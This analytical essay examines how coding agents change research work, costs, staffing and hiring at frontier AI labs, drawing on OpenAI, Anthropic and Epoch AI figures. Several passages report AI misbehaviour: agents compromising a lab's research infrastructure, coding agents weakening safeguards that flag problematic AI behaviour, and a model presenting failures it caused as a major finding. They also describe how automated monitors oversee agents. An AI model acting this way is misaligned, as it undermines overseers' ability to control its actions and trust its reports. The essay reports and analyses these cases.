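That seems to fit the second prediction, but the share price is a strong alternative explanation. Stock-based pay accounts for $1.9 billion of the increase, and cash pay for only $510 million. The company records a larger expense for the same number of shares when each share is worth more, and Anthropic's revenue had grown fourteenfold over the same year. Testing the effect would require comparing the gains of researchers with good judgment to those of engineers whose work coding agents now do. The total doesn't allow that comparison because it combines their pay with that of salespeople, lawyers and everyone else on the payroll.

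Labor's share of costs seems to be falling, rather than rising as expected. Anthropic's personnel expenses fell from about 46% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 19% a year later. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, and personnel made up only about a quarter of its combined spending on staff, compute and infrastructure. However, much of that compute was used to serve customers rather than for research.

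OpenAI's figures are more relevant because they cover only researchers. In November 2026, OpenAI put the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices (what outside customers pay), or $600,000 a year over 250 working days. Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough comparison with the cost of a person. Even if all 5,300 employees had been there for the whole first half of the year, $3.152 billion would come to about $1.2 million each on an annual basis, and the true average was higher. So the agents of a typical OpenAI researcher, valued at list prices, may cost up to half as much as an employee at a rival lab. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports a trend steep enough that another month or two of growth would close most of the gap.

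List prices overstate what OpenAI pays to run its own models. But when chips are short, they are a reasonable measure of the revenue it gives up, since it could have sold the same tokens to customers.

### Reading a falling labor share

The third prediction may still hold even though people's share of spending on research labor is falling. That share was close to 100% before agents and is now clearly lower. In the second row of the table above, it also drops by half when agents take over coding. Labs are still handing over new tasks, so they keep repeating that step, and each repetition can hide the rise that follows.

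The lab also buys more of what has become cheaper. If a researcher's agents produce 50 times as many tokens, the lab will spend more on chips for that researcher unless the price per token also falls by a factor of 50.

Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more research compute, because better ideas are worth little without chips to test them on. The post uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose a lab spends $55 million on researchers and $45 million on research compute, and AI then makes the same researchers twice as productive at no cost. Under this formula, the lab would want to double its compute spending to $90 million. Progress and the value of each researcher's hour would then both double,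 but if pay stayed the same, researchers' share of spending would fall from 55% to 38%.

Pay would have to double to bring the share back to 55%, and it won't necessarily do so. A lab pays what it takes to keep someone from leaving, which depends on what other labs offer and what the person's equity might be worth. If only one lab were hiring, an hour of a researcher's work could become ten times as valuable without any increase in salary. Competition among five labs could raise pay sharply even if agents had changed nothing. Higher pay may eventually draw more people into the field, but in the short run it mostly moves existing researchers between labs.

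For the same reason, the quarter of Anthropic's spending that goes to people is poor evidence that chips limit its research more than people do. No lab can hire another thousand experienced researchers at the going price. The inference would work if Anthropic could buy as much of each input as it wanted at the going price, because it would then keep buying whichever produced more research per dollar.

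A lab could run a better test with its own records. It would take a fixed list of tasks that agents already did a year ago and measure how far the cost of doing each one well has fallen. It would then compare spending on those tasks with the value of the human work they support. If agents' share of the total shrank as they got cheaper, the tasks are complements and Baumol's reasoning applies. If it grew, the elasticity of substitution is above 1, and plentiful agent labor is making up for scarce human judgment.

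## Which research tasks agents do and which stay with people

A lab's accounts show how much it spends on agents, but not which tasks the agents do. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on those tasks from their own records. The two companies counted different things, and an AI model did much of the grading.

### What researchers hand over

In its September report, OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output, measured in tokens, by Epoch AI's six phases of research. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were producing more in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the output.

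Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers who needed help with experiments. Fewer people came in 2026, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. Researchers also posted less in one of the main channels for technical questions and, as far as OpenAI knows, didn't take those questions to another channel run by people. When an agent answers such a question, no colleague has to stop work to help.

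Token counts are a poor guide to who does the planning. An agent that watches a training run all night can produce a lot of text, while a decision to drop a project fits in one sentence. Even if agents made half of a lab's big decisions, planning could be a tiny share of their tokens. The counts also leave out human work, so they can't show what fraction of all coding or monitoring is done by agents.

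Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers still direct and review much of that code, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how many hours of human work it took.

### How often agents succeed without help

OpenAI also estimates how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. An AI classifier judges the outcome, and OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. The September figures leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This makes the rates more accurate for the remaining tasks, but it excludes the many research results that nobody can confirm quickly.

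In the six months before the September report, people stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November figures. For these, OpenAI updated its method and counted only tasks agents completed without human intervention.

| Time a person would need | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
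| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The human time saved depends on what happens after an agent fails. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes 15 minutes. If the researcher does the whole task by hand whenever the agent fails, a 23% success rate brings the average human time down to about 2.6 hours, and a 46% rate to 1.9 hours. Doubling the success rate therefore cuts human time by only about a quarter. This is a pessimistic case, since many failing agents succeed after a short hint. But OpenAI counts interventions rather than minutes, so its data don't include the supervision time, s, used in the earlier formulas.

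Agents' success also varies widely within engineering, the part of research that most people expected AI to automate first. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but at 25% of tasks in writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. Monitoring may be easier because crashes are obvious, whereas serving code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter.

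That spread makes the rise since March hard to interpret because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If they delegated only these two kinds of work and the agents never improved, raising monitoring from 10% to 40% of the tasks would still lift the overall success rate from 30% to 47%. The rise could also understate the agents' improvement, because OpenAI observed in September that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower success rates.

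Giving every new model the same tasks avoids the problem. Anthropic has each new Claude model speed up a program that trains a small AI model, as much as it can while the program still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The models have clearly improved at this task, but few research tasks have a goal that can be measured by timing.

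Anthropic reports higher success than OpenAI on everyday work. In May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, up from about 26% six months earlier. In one such case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours by testing one setting at a time. A person would normally have taken two to three days.

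Another copy of Claude graded these sessions and counted one as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. If the engineer missed a mistake, the grader may well have missed it too. The two companies' rates aren't comparable because their tasks, graders and definitions of difficulty all differ.

### How much of the work AI leads

Success rates cover only the tasks that people delegate to agents. If a researcher never asks an agent what the team should study next, that task doesn't affect the success rate. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an automation index that starts from all of the company's research and development work.

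IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each task and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model rated the result on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. The index weights tasks by the human working time they take, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains.

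In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above the level of collaboration, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none was fully autonomous.

The value of f, the automated share in the earlier formulas, depends on which work in the index counts as automated. If only fully autonomous work counts, f is 0. If everything Claude leads counts, f is 0.26, and the gain is at most 1.35x under fixed proportions and full redeployment. If collaboration also counts, f is more than 0.9 and the maximum gain is above 10x, but this ignores the hours that people spend collaborating.

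Those hours are probably most of the total. Subtracting the 26% that Claude leads from the 90% leaves at least 64% of the weighted work in collaboration. AI merely helps or plays no part in less than 10%. If the weights reflect current working hours, Anthropic's staff spend most of their time directing and completing work that agents have partly done, and much less on tasks where AI does little or nothing.

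The exact numbers are uncertain because Claude may judge its own contribution too generously or too harshly, and a second copy of Claude could share the error. A steady bias would distort the level more than the trend. The trend can also mislead, because a task counts toward the 26% only once Claude leads it. If many tasks were just short of that threshold in the spring, a modest improvement would have moved them all past it within a few months.

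The sample also comes from written records, so the index probably misses some of the least automated work. For example, a lunch conversation that decides which of two projects goes ahead may leave no trace in Slack. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations, give them access to its internal data, and have them monitor metrics such as this one. These evaluators could check the ratings for a few hundred tasks by asking the staff who do those tasks to rate them too.

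### Where agents' judgment falls short

The table sorts the work that remains by why people still do it.

| Work that stays with people | Main reason | What would let agents take over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing questions, judging ideas, recognizing dead ends | Agents aren't good enough | Better judgment |
| Deciding which results to trust | Agents aren't good enough | More reliable checking, including of their own work |
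| Applying what colleagues know but never wrote down | People hold knowledge that agents lack | Better records and access to them |
| Setting priorities, scaling up, pausing, deploying | The lab reserves the decision | A change of policy |
| Reviewing the most worrying behavior of agents | The lab reserves the decision | Trust in automated oversight |

Epoch AI has tested agents' judgment on its staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the method. Each task has a rubric listing the points on which Epoch AI would assess an employee's work, and a model that met every point could take over the task. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the points on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or returned all of this work if an employee had submitted it. A person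 has to find the faults before fixing them, so work that is 65% right can save much less than 65% of the time.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models. Again, none met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. In the October test, Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that call for judgment. The models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that a team could carry out.

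In the same test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would have suspected the setup first. In a lab, a mistake like this could lead a team to spend time studying an effect that doesn't exist.

Epoch AI removed a simple charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. The remaining tasks are harder, so the scores understate progress in this respect. Epoch AI also doesn't train frontier models, so its scores are only indirect evidence about work at a lab that does.

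Anthropic's experiments also suggest that agents do much better once a person has set the goal. In one, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents, which proposed and ran every experiment themselves, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time and cost roughly $18,000. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

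Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment directly. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour that set the work back. Anthropic then showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

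Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so the researcher's choice should have been easy to beat. Even so, the newer model failed to beat it in more than a third of them. Because the sample is small, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The results suggest that Claude's judgment is improving, but they don't show that it chooses better than researchers do in general.

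Researchers at OpenAI gave a similarly mixed account in interviews for the November report. According to The Rundown AI, they criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless work produced in bulk. They said people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed in the interviews. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

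One person's expectation is weak evidence, and it is hard to say who deserves credit for an idea that came out of weeks of work with an agent. The change from one model to the next is more informative, because many researchers expected to keep coming up with ideas themselves long after agents had taken over other tasks. If agents also start to supply good ideas, people will have more proposals to choose from and more results to check.

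A large volume of AI output can require a lot of checking, as OpenAI has found. On October 6, it released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

### What people know that agents don't

Some tasks stay with people because agents lack the information they need. A researcher may remember that a colleague tried the same idea two years ago and abandoned it for a reason nobody recorded, or may know that one cluster gives slightly odd results. A more capable model would still lack this information, as would a brilliant new employee on the first day.

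The decline of OpenAI's office hours suggests much of this advantage is temporary. Researchers used to need a colleague who knew the internal systems, but now an agent that can read the code and logs often finds the fault. Agents may even have the advantage when the information exists but is spread over too many places for one person to track. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated the job would have taken a person four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind.

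Knowledge that people use but can't state is harder to pass on. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple one. The examples contained the information, but the model didn't draw the right lesson from them. Such failures are partly a lack of knowledge and partly poor judgment, so better records alone won't fix them.

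### Decisions that labs reserve for people

Tasks can usefully be classified by whether the lab would hand them over if agents did them as well as people. The lab would clearly hand over debugging but might keep the decision to release a model for people. Research priorities are in between, because agents don't yet set them well and OpenAI also says that people should stay in charge of them.

The case for leaving such decisions to people is strongest when they concern the agents themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. An agent could have helped plan those measures, but few people would want it to decide whether they were necessary. In October, according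 to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. This reason for human control would remain if agents became more capable, and might grow stronger.

The decisions reserved for people can be small. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, fixed it and tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Approval may take the engineer a minute if they trust the tests, or an hour if they read every line of the fix.

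Anthropic's oversight of its agents shows how a lab can limit the hours spent on work reserved for people. One automated system checks actions before agents carry them out, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, of which roughly the 50 most urgent go to people, IT之家 reports. At half an hour each, those 50 would take 25 hours a week, while all 100,000 would take 50,000 hours, the full-time work of more than a thousand people.

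## How labs move staff to the work that remains

When agents take over a task, the people who used to do it get some of their time back. Suppose an engineer spent four hours a day writing code to test new models, and agents now write it with an hour of the engineer's supervision. The engineer could use the other three hours to find out why a model scored badly, a task agents still do poorly. The engineer could also start more agents and review their work, or request many more tests because each one now takes less work.

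If interpreting results slows the research down most, extra agents and tests only add to the results that need interpreting. The lab's gain from moving people to unautomated tasks depends on how good they are at those tasks.

### What a moved hour is worth

Under fixed proportions, automating half the work can double output, by the formula given earlier. This result assumes that everyone who moves is immediately as good at the remaining work as the people already doing it. Let q be the value of an hour of work by someone who has moved, relative to an hour by an experienced person.

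Take a lab with 50 people who write code and 50 who choose experiments and interpret results. Agents take over the coding, and all 50 engineers change jobs. If q is 0.4, they add as much as 20 experienced people would. The lab now has the equivalent of 70 people on work that used to have 50, so output rises to 1.4x instead of 2x. For any automated share f, the formula is

gain = 1 + q × f/(1 − f)

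| Share of work automated | q = 0.1 | q = 0.4 | q = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26% (the share Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026) | 1.04x | 1.14x | 1.35x |
| 50% | 1.1x | 1.4x | 2x |
| 90% | 1.9x | 4.6x | 10x |

f/(1 − f) is the number of people who arrive for each person already doing the work. One newcomer joins each experienced person when half the tasks are automated, and nine do when 90% are. The newcomers' average ability matters far more at the higher level, and it probably falls, because a lab is likely to move its most suitable people early. If q drops from 0.4 to 0.1 as automation rises from 50% to 90%, the gain grows only from 1.4x to 1.9x, while the ceiling grows from 2x to 10x.

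In this formula, freed hours add nothing unless staff spend them on the unautomated tasks. If the 50 engineers spend half their time supervising agents or ordering extra tests, the gain is 1.2x. Easier substitution between tasks raises all these numbers but leaves the proportional effect of q unchanged. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the same lab gains 2x if no one moves, 2.8x if everyone moves at q = 0.4, and 4x if everyone moves at q = 1.

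### What makes people easy or hard to move

How much a lab gains from moving staff depends partly on how it divided the work before. A researcher who used to debug code in the morning and interpret results in the afternoon can now interpret results all day. They have nothing new to learn, so q is close to 1, at least until fatigue sets in. An engineer who has spent years keeping thousands of chips working together has much more to learn. Two labs could therefore automate the same share of their work and gain very different amounts, because one employs more specialists.

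Research judgment takes years to acquire, partly because feedback is slow. People learn to choose experiments by choosing them and seeing the results. A small experiment may produce a result within a day, but a core training run can take three months, so someone who decides what goes into it gets at most about four such lessons a year.

Newcomers also need help from experienced colleagues. If an hour of a newcomer's work is worth 0.4 of an experienced hour but takes ten minutes of an experienced colleague's time, its net value is only about 0.23 of an experienced hour. With 90% of the work automated, there are nine newcomers for each experienced person, and together they would need 90 minutes of that person's time every hour. The lab would have to move people in stages or have agents answer most of the newcomers' questions.

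Even researchers with good judgment are useful only if there are enough separate decisions for them to make. Twenty small projects can use twenty leads, but a core training run combines many changes into one model, and adding ten people to the decision about what to include doesn't increase the number of models.

Chips are much easier to move than people, since no lab could retrain most of a research team in a week. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, OpenAI reports, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the lost allocation, so the total barely changed.

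### Where the freed hours went at Anthropic

In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) studied what its staff did with AI. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analyzed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August of that year.

Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. For almost every kind of task, they reported spending somewhat less time and producing considerably more. Someone might, for example, fix many more bugs while spending slightly less time debugging. Staff therefore used much of the gain to do more of the work they already did.

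Staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. That would be about 16% of all their work. It included documentation, interactive dashboards and exploratory projects that would not have been worth doing by hand. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem. That might well speed up research, but a nicer dashboard probably won't.

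Some people spent much longer on tasks they did with Claude, because they had to clean up its code or understand code they hadn't written. One person estimated that at least 70% of their work had become reviewing and revising code instead of writing it.

The transcripts suggest that each session needed less supervision. The average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1 in six months, while Claude's longest unbroken series of actions grew from about 10 to 21. But the sample can't show how many sessions staff started. If they started twice as many, they spent more time supervising overall.

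Anthropic concedes its data don't show how people spent the time they saved. They may have used it for more engineering, other work, checking Claude's output, or life outside the office. The survey covered categories of coding work, so if someone moved an hour from debugging to choosing experiments, it would record the hour saved but not its new use.

The answers have other weaknesses. Respondents weren't anonymous to their employer, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to reply. The models were also much weaker than today's, and the answers came a year before Anthropic found that Claude led a quarter of its research and development work.

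The study shows people moving into kinds of engineering they hadn't done before. Backend engineers built user interfaces, and safety researchers built interactive charts of their data. One engineer said that building, scheduling meetings and revising used to take a couple of weeks but could now fit into a working session of a couple of hours.

In moves like these, agents raise q because they supply the technical skill that the person lacks. It is much less clear that they can do this for an engineer who moves to choosing research directions, since agents are weak at that themselves. Anthropic's staff mostly did high-level design themselves, and reported the smallest productivity gains from Claude in design and planning. They also said that the boundary between the work they delegate and the work they keep was shifting. Design and planning of code rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use in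 the six months before the survey.

### More agents for each person

At OpenAI, part of the freed time goes into managing agents. Johnston and colleagues measured how many agents people ran at once on Codex during one week in June 2026. Nearly 29% of users at OpenAI had five or more running at some point. Only 11% never had more than one, compared with 67% of users at other organizations.

Agent use at OpenAI kept rising. The Rundown AI reports that in October the average researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

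The time researchers spend supervising agents depends on how closely they watch them. If each agent workday requires half an hour of instruction and review, 5.7 agent workdays take up nearly three hours of a researcher's day. At ten minutes each, they take less than an hour. A lab that doubled the number of agents per person without reducing the attention each one needs could use up the hours it had hoped to move to other work.

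OpenAI's staff also cross job boundaries. More than a quarter of what its business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). This can help research indirectly if a finance analyst no longer has to ask an engineer for a script. But like Anthropic's backend engineers, the business staff moved into work that agents do well.

Staff can switch tools very quickly. Johnston and colleagues found that in legal, recruiting and similar departments at OpenAI, Codex went from about 20% to 75% of AI output within a month in the spring of 2026, while the company ran training sessions and collected feedback. Changing which tasks people do may take longer. The same paper cites a field experiment by Dillon and others (2025), in which an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved workers time, but there was little evidence that it changed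 which tasks they did.

Johnston and colleagues compare the spread of agents to the electrification of factories. Many factory owners replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and changed nothing else. The larger gains came from rearranging the factory floor around smaller motors, which took decades. A lab can regroup its teams far more easily than a factory can move its machines, but it still has to find people who can lead the new teams, however cheap its software is.

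The best-documented redeployment at OpenAI is small. A team stopped holding office hours and used the time to improve other systems. Its members probably already knew that work, so q would have been close to 1. The drop in help-channel posts can't show how many hours were saved or what the former helpers did next.

People still take their hard questions to colleagues. One Anthropic employee told the company's interviewers that Claude had cut their dependence on their team by 80%, but that "the last 20% is crucial". If the remaining questions are the ones that take longest to answer, an 80% drop in questions saves much less than 80% of the time colleagues spent answering.

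OpenAI's researchers have also been running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, though the company had far more computing power by then. If people still have to interpret most of the results, that work could take up many of the hours that automation frees.

### Changing jobs without changing titles

Changes in whom a lab employs don't reliably show whether its existing staff have moved to different work. Suppose a lab has 500 engineers and 500 researchers. If it hires 250 more researchers, their share of the technical staff rises from 50% to 60%, although nobody has moved. If 200 engineers instead start choosing experiments full time, the list of employees stays the same.

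Job titles are little help in tracking which staff have moved into research. OpenAI and Anthropic both use "member of technical staff" for engineers as well as researchers. In OpenAI's figures on agent use, a "researcher" is anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An engineer in that organization could switch to research full time and be counted as a researcher both before and after.

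Job advertisements are poor evidence of how labs move staff. Frontier labs advertised both engineering and research roles from 2024 to 2026, but one advertisement can fill ten positions or none. An engineering job in 2026 may also consist largely of judging agents' work, which wouldn't be clear from the title. Anthropic grew more than fivefold in 21 months, so an increase in one kind of opening may only reflect overall growth.

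Public data are therefore too sparse to show whether labs have shifted their hiring from engineering toward research, and there is even less data on how many engineers have moved into research within a lab. A lab could measure these internal moves by tracking how the same employees spend a typical week from year to year, since counting job titles at the beginning and end would miss most of them.

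A survey of 101 people at OpenAI gives a rough idea of how staff value colleagues compared with agents. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, The Rundown AI reports. If respondents meant that 60 people with agents would get as much done as 100 without, agents multiply output per person by about 1.67. With half the work automated, that would require a q of about 0.67 in the formula for imperfect redeployment.

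The survey's design gives reason to doubt that number. People were answering a hypothetical question and probably imagined losing their least productive colleagues. Three months is also too short for a team to feel the loss of the people who would have had its next good idea.

### Whether engineers can become research leads

Many engineers at frontier labs have watched hundreds of experiments succeed or fail, and know how a bug can look like a discovery. In Epoch AI's October test, GPT-6 Astra mistook failures caused by its own settings for an important finding. A good engineer would probably have caught that mistake, even one who had never had an original research idea. If much of the unautomated work is this kind of checking, q could be high from the start.

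Agents may also speed up the learning. If testing an idea takes two working days instead of ten, someone who runs one test at a time can see the results of about 125 choices a year instead of 25. That is much better practice than earlier researchers got, at least for questions that small experiments can answer.

The main reason for doubt is that research judgment seems to vary greatly even among professional researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's respondents estimated a 6.25x gap between the best and the median. If that gap applied to each hour of work, an hour from an engineer who reached the median would be worth only 0.16 of an hour from the best researcher. The calculation is crude because the respondents were comparing whole companies, but it suggests that a lab can't replace its best few people with a large number of average ones.

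Poor judgment can also waste other inputs, such as chips. Suppose a lab has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, but its experienced leads have time to plan only 60, and one in ten of those finds an improvement. If former engineers plan the other 40 and succeed half as often, the lab gets eight improvements a month instead of six. But if the leads had time to plan all 100, giving 40 of them to the former engineers would cut the number from ten to eight.

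Moving engineers into research can also weaken engineering. One of Anthropic's security engineers described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would recognize the problem. Johnston and colleagues cite Hitzig and others (2026), who argue that delegating to agents makes expertise in a field more valuable, since somebody has to supervise and verify the work. A lab that turned its best security engineer into a mediocre research lead could lose an expert reviewer without gaining good research leadership.

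The answer probably differs by task. Engineers should be able to take over designing and checking well-defined experiments fairly quickly, and many already do some of this work. Choosing which problems a lab should bet on is harder to learn and needs fewer people. If agents take over the more teachable tasks first, q will fall over time, even if engineers are as talented as before, because the remaining jobs will be the hardest to learn.

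### How junior staff would learn

Junior staff used to develop much of their judgment through routine work that agents now do. Someone debugging a difficult problem reads a lot of code unrelated to the fault, and learns how the system works by doing so. Several people told Anthropic that they now do less of this because Claude locates the fault directly. One senior engineer mainly used AI when they already knew what a good answer should look like, an ability they had developed by programming without it.

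People need coding skills to supervise Claude, but relying on Claude may weaken those skills. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also notes recent evidence that heavy reliance on AI may slow the development of skills. Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally do a task by hand to stay in practice.

Other staff were less worried. One senior engineer was sad that juniors asked fewer questions, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. Fixing crashes may also be a slow way to learn which research questions are worth asking. A junior researcher who wrote down a prediction before each of a hundred experiments and compared it with the result might learn more about choosing experiments than one who spent the same months debugging. A lab would have to set aside time for this, since the agents don't need anyone's predictions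 to run the experiments.

If juniors do stop acquiring judgment, the number of experts would shrink slowly. Suppose a lab has 100 people with good research judgment and loses a tenth of them every year. Normally ten juniors develop enough judgment to replace them. If only five do, the lab still has about 90 experts after two years and 80 after five. Agents have improved far more than that in a single year, so the loss of experts would matter most if agents stayed poor at judgment for a long time.

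Weaker supervision could do harm sooner, because a junior engineer who reviews an agent's code must already be able to recognize a bad solution, and may never have had the chance to write one.

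## How many researchers labs have and how fast they can add more

Most of the calculations so far hold lab headcount constant, but frontier labs are hiring very quickly. How much this eases the limit that human researchers place on progress depends mostly on how many new hires do research and how soon they become useful.

### The latest counts

Anthropic told US regulators that it had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, which makes its count the most reliable. OpenAI's numbers come from the press. In March, Fortune (2026) repeated a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed sources, that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and wanted about 8,000 by the end of the year. Palazzolo's organization chart, *OpenAI*, still listed roughly 4,500 after a July update. Hiring may have stalled, but it seems more likely that nobody had updated that number. TrueUp, a job-tracking site, lists 6,000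 OpenAI employees but gives no date.

OpenAI and Anthropic had thousands of full-time staff in September 2025, but far fewer than Google DeepMind, according to Epoch AI (2025). Two months later OpenAI had more than 3,000 employees, according to Palazzolo and Muppidi's chart *OpenAI*, so DeepMind probably had well over 3,000. CNBC reported in October 2025 that Meta's AI division had just under 3,000 people after the company cut about 600 jobs there.

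DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese labs, is much smaller. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found more than 200 authors on five of its papers.

| Lab | People | Who they are | Date | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | about 5,300 | all employees | September 2026 | company filing |
| OpenAI | about 4,500 | all employees | March 2026 | press report, unnamed sources |
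| Google DeepMind | probably well over 3,000 | staff of Google's main AI division | September 2025 | estimate from the comparison with OpenAI |
| Meta | just under 3,000 | staff of its AI division | October 2025 | press report |
| DeepSeek | more than 200 | authors of research papers | early 2025 | outside count |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the labs, even apart from their dates. According to Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of staff, revenue and computing power, many OpenAI employees do support work that Google may assign to people outside its AI division. The division's headcount may also leave out people elsewhere at Google who work on AI. Labs also differ in what they outsource, so two labs with equal headcounts can have different amounts of labor.

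Only the DeepSeek figure is a count of researchers. It is rough because some authors may have left and some researchers may not be listed on any of the five papers. For the other labs, the number of research staff can only be guessed. If a third of Anthropic's employees did research or directly supported it, its research staff would number about 1,800.

### How much of Anthropic's growth went into research

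Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300, doubling about every eight and a half months. It had grown even faster before that, from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 late that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Its growth rate has slowed a little, but it is adding many more people. It added about 215 in 2023, 640 in 2024, and nearly 4,400 in the 21 months after that. To double again at the same rate, it would have to add another 5,300 by the middle of June 2027.

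OpenAI has grown more slowly. Its headcount rose from 770 in late 2023 to about 4,500 in March 2026, doubling every ten or eleven months, and its target of 8,000 implies about the same rate. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also found that staff at some frontier companies had at least doubled every year. The companies' growth may not be sustainable, according to the post, because it depends on revenue catching up with their need for capital.

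Many of the labs' new employees work in sales. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, categorized the labs' open positions in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of them at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related jobs made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Some of the technical hiring is also for customers, including the 17% of OpenAI's openings that were for people who help clients put AI to use.

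OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development made up 3% of its listed jobs, so it must have listed about 700 in total. About 50 of those were for research, but a lab may recruit its best-known researchers without advertising.

Suppose 400 of Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 did research. If research kept its share of the total, Anthropic would now have about 2,250 researchers, and their number would have doubled about every eight and a half months. If only 12% of the people added since then went into research, it would have about 920, with a doubling about every 17 months. The actual number is probably in between, because the 12% leaves out engineers who support research and because sales made up a smaller share of job openings a year earlier.

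By contrast, 36% of DeepMind's openings were in research and only 6% in sales and marketing, because Google distributes its models through products it already has, according to *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a personal newsletter. A lab inside a large company can apparently hire researchers without also building a sales force, so its total headcount may be a better guide to the size of its research staff.

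### Where new researchers come from

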